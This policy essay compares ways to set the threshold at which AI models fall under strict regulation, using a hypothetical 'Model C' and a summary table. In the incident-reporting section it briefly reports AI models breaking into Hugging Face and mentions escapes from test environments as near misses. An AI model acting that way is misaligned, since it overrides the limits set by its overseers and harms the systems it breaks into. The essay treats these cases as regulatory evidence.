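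A regulator that reviews the tier every January and July and gives 60 days' notice of changes could bring Model C into it by about October 2027.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It is meant to force legislators to reconsider the rule, but they might not. The Export Administration Act, the main legal basis for the old computer controls, expired in 1994. Congress later revived it, but it expired again in 2001. Both times the president kept the controls going under emergency powers, the second time for 17 years.

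Neither the EU line nor California's has an expiry date. The Commission's power to amend the EU line lasts five years, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

If a whole safety law expired during a political deadlock, developers would have no duties. A safer version would let only the line expire, with a stricter one replacing it by default. For example, a line of 10^25 could fall to 10^24 on January 1, 2029, unless the regulator justified keeping it. Companies that wanted to keep the old line would have to persuade the regulator to act and could not rely on delay. Model C would enter the tier on that date, 22 months after its release.

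### Lines that move by formula

A formula can move the line without anyone making a decision. Bank regulators use one to identify the banks whose failure would threaten the world's financial system. A bank's score depends on its share of all large banks' combined size, cross-border lending and other measures. Some banks shrank their balance sheets around the reporting date to lower their scores. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which designs the method, proposed using averages over the year instead.

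The line could instead be set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that this line would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That steadiness would help a regulator plan its staffing. None of the EU and state laws uses a line of this kind. If Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest run, the line would now be at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 would probably be above it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Model C would be below it.

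A line set at a tenth of the largest training run rises as the leading developers build larger models, although the older models don't become any safer. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP would raise the line to 5 × 10^26 and free most of its competitors from their duties. If the largest run grew fivefold a year while the compute required for a given ability fell sixfold, an ability that required compute equal to the line would require only a thirtieth of the new line a year later. The size of the largest run may also be secret, and then other developers couldn't work out where the line is.

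Another formula moves the line the other way. Some researchers have proposed measuring "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could set its line at 10^25 FLOP of 2023-level compute. After three years, the actual line would be:

if methods improve 2.8-fold a year: 10^25 / 2.8^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

if methods improve sixfold a year: 10^25 / 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP

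Model C is above both numbers, so its developer would have known before training that the strict duties applied. But the two numbers differ tenfold, and the article on compute thresholds notes that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. The line would also cover far too many models for a small regulator, since more than 200 were already above 10^23 FLOP when the article appeared. The duties for most of these models might be light, but the strictest tier would then need some other test.

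### The number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies must publish their user numbers every six months. Once the Commission designates a service, the service has four months to comply with duties that include assessing its risks and paying for a yearly audit. The Commission must adjust the 45 million threshold if the EU's population changes enough.

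This procedure works, but it takes time. The Chinese shopping site Temu entered the EU market in April 2023, the Commission designated it in May 2024, and the strict duties began to apply about 17 months after it arrived. AI services can grow faster. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 41 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million in the next six months.

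The number of users can also affect a model's tier under the AI Act. Under the provision quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the Commission can place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the strict tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include test results, the number of registered end users and reach in the EU market. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on that market. As of December 2026, there is no public record of the Commission using this power.

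A user count comes too late for dangers that a developer has to find before release, and it misses people who run downloaded copies. Supporters can reply that the line is meant for everyday harm, and that regulators can count the users of each app instead of the copies of the model.

Counting by app has its own weakness, which Model C illustrates. Suppose a law for AI models copied the 45 million test, and the EU users numbered 20 million at the end of March, 40 million at the end of April and 60 million at the end of each of the next four months. The average for the six months to August is then:

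(20 + 40 + 60 + 60 + 60 + 60) / 6 = 50 million

The Commission could designate the model in September, and the duties would start in January 2028. But if the Commission counted only the company's own app, the average would be 25 million and could never exceed 30 million, so the model would stay outside the tier.

### The company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky overnight if the company's processes fail. By contrast, drug regulators can work product by product because a drug changes little after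 it leaves the factory.

One argument for covering the company is that some risks can't be detected from any model's compute. A developer might fail to guard a valuable training method from foreign spies, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Covering the company also avoids questions about what counts as training compute. For example, if a covered model discovers a more efficient design, is a new model that uses the design covered too? States could answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not in another.

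A company could try to stay below the line by splitting its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already look through such arrangements, and that attempts would be obvious because there are so few developers. They have a weaker answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the line. They expect the largest developers to need special rules even then, and recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. On how to regulate companies that trail the frontier, they write that "we do not have any very good answer." Ball has since joined OpenAI, which their rule would cover.

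Revenue is another way to identify large companies. Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue for this test in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in a test that would exempt many of them.

Appenzeller and Perault argue that development costs are hard to assign because companies build on one another's models. DeepSeek, for example, made one of its small models by fine-tuning a version of Meta's Llama. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that both companies' research behind the model cost closer to $1 billion. A spending test could therefore give results that differ by a factor of a million, depending on which costs it counts. Revenue is easier to measure, and a company with revenue can pay lawyers and auditors.

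Companies' differing ability to afford compliance is a good argument for a revenue threshold, but revenue shows little about how dangerous a company's models are, especially if it gives them away. The level of the threshold also matters. Appenzeller and Perault mention proposals ranging from $5 million in Colorado to $100 billion in Texas. When they wrote, the Texas figure would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic.

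SB 53 combines a revenue test with its compute line. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, listed more ways for a company to count as large, including a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion in capital raised and 500 AI staff. The company's systems would also have had to exceed a capability threshold set by a new state commission, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

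The White House uses a voluntary version of the company approach. Under the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, six of them agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in December. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The three-month deadline is faster than any of the laws, but the accord covers only companies that join.

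Model C's developer is far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. If one in 20 of the 50 million people who use its own app paid $10 a month, the developer would take in $300 million a year and also stay below California's revenue threshold.

### Tested capability

Developers already use capability tests in their own safety policies to decide which precautions a model needs, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a July 2025 draft would also have required them to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and what they did about it. None of these policies uses test results to decide which companies the law covers. The EU could do so through its power of designation, because Annex XIII includes benchmarks.

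Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a bad test result brings strict duties, developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Developers can also game the test, as Volkswagen did. For years it sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Outside researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

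A regulator can reduce both problems by doing the tests itself or choosing who does them. This is easiest with open-weight models, because testers can download them without the developer's permission. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, a month after the model's release. Testing therefore suits the cheap open-weight models that criteria based on compute or the company tend to miss, although it usually starts after the model is public.

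Staffing limits how many models a regulator can evaluate. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's AI evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. If an evaluation took four people six weeks, the unit could finish fewer than 80 a year, even if it did nothing else. That is enough for the leading models but not for the thousands that developers upload to Hugging Face, so the regulator would still have to choose which models to evaluate. The number of users or downloads could help it decide.

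A tier based only on ability would also ignore the risk from weak safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's models fall below California's line, even though government tests found them far easier to hijack or trick than similar American models.

If Model C were good at hacking, a public test could show it by April 2027. But this design would probably not cover Model C if it were an ordinary chatbot that sometimes gave bad medical advice, however many people used it.

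### Reported incidents

A regulator can also wait for evidence of harm and then impose stricter duties on the product involved. Aviation has excellent accident investigators, but even there one accident may not be enough to prompt action. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. American authorities did not ground the 737 MAX until March 2019, three days after a second crash killed 157.

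The duty to report serious incidents applies mainly to models already in the strict tier. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reported. The EU now has separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers. These could give the EU information that the developer of a model below the line had no duty to report.

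California also accepts reports from the public. But the state will anonymize its yearly summary of incidents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), so legislators could not use it to single out a model.

The obvious objection to waiting for an incident is that somebody has to be hurt first. Counting near misses, such as escapes from a test environment, and acting on the first credible report instead of waiting for a pattern would each partly address this. Neither helps much if the first incident is a catastrophe or if the model is already on thousands of private computers. Model C would enter the tier only after a reported incident.

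### A baseline for every developer

In November, the Governor of California recommended baseline standards and independent testing for all AI companies. A rule requiring these would make the choice of trigger less important. Model C's developer, for example, would have to arrange a test before release.

Requiring a full evaluation of every model could cost too much for a company with 40 employees, and it would take far more testers than exist now. The state could instead require a short screening test for most models and a full evaluation only for those that do well on dangerous tasks. These recommendations are not yet law, and their effect would depend heavily on how demanding the baseline is.

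### Certainty, lobbying and speed

Developers plan large training runs months in advance, so they have good reason to want a line that won't change halfway through. A regulator can protect them by applying a new line only to training that starts after a notice period. But at the sixfold yearly rate, the compute required for a given ability falls about 2.4-fold during six months' notice, so the regulator can compensate by setting the new line 2.4 times lower than it otherwise would.

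Lobbying is harder to deal with. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, removing provisions that included the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope. Every review gives companies another chance to argue for a weaker rule. A formula gives them fewer chances, but a mistake in it lasts longer.

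Leaving the decision to legislators doesn't keep lobbyists out, and it adds months to every correction. As a reasonable compromise, legislators could set a range, such as 10^24 to 10^26, and let an agency choose a number within it on fixed dates, with published reasons that a court can review. Companies would know the strictest rule they might face, and elected officials would still decide how far the law could reach. EU law already lets the Commission change the number, but it sets no range or fixed dates.

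### Model C under each design

The dates in the table assume that every institution acts promptly.

| Design | Who decides | Used for AI by December 2026 | When it would cover Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present compute lines | Nobody, the number is fixed | Yes | Never |
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Power exists, line unchanged | December 2027 to March 2028, if the line falls more than threefold |
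| California's yearly advice | Legislature | First advice due January 2027 | January 2028 or 2029, if the line falls more than 33-fold; lighter duties only |
| Review every six months | Agency | No | About October 2027, if the agency lowers the line enough |
| Expiring number with a stricter default | Agency, or nobody if it does nothing | No | January 2029 |
| A tenth of the largest run | Formula | No | Never |
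| 2023-level effective compute | Formula, once somebody sets the rate | No | Before training |
| 45 million EU users | Commission | For platforms and search engines, not models | January 2028, or never if only the company's own app counts |
| EU designation under Annex XIII | Commission | No public case below the line | From summer 2027, at the Commission's discretion |
| $1 billion in research spending | Formula | No | Never |
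| $500 million in revenue | Formula | Yes, combined with compute | Never at the assumed income |
| White House accord | The company | Yes, voluntary | Only if it joins |
| Tested capability | Agency or outside testers | In developers' own policies | April 2027, if tests find a dangerous ability |
| Reported incidents | Agency | Reporting duties only | After the first reported serious incident |
| Baseline for every developer | State | Recommended in California | Before release |

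Only effective compute and the baseline would cover Model C before anyone could download it. They would also cover many harmless models, so they are practical only if the test most developers face is quick and cheap. The other designs that cover Model C do so after release, when the company can still improve its own app and future versions but cannot recall the file.
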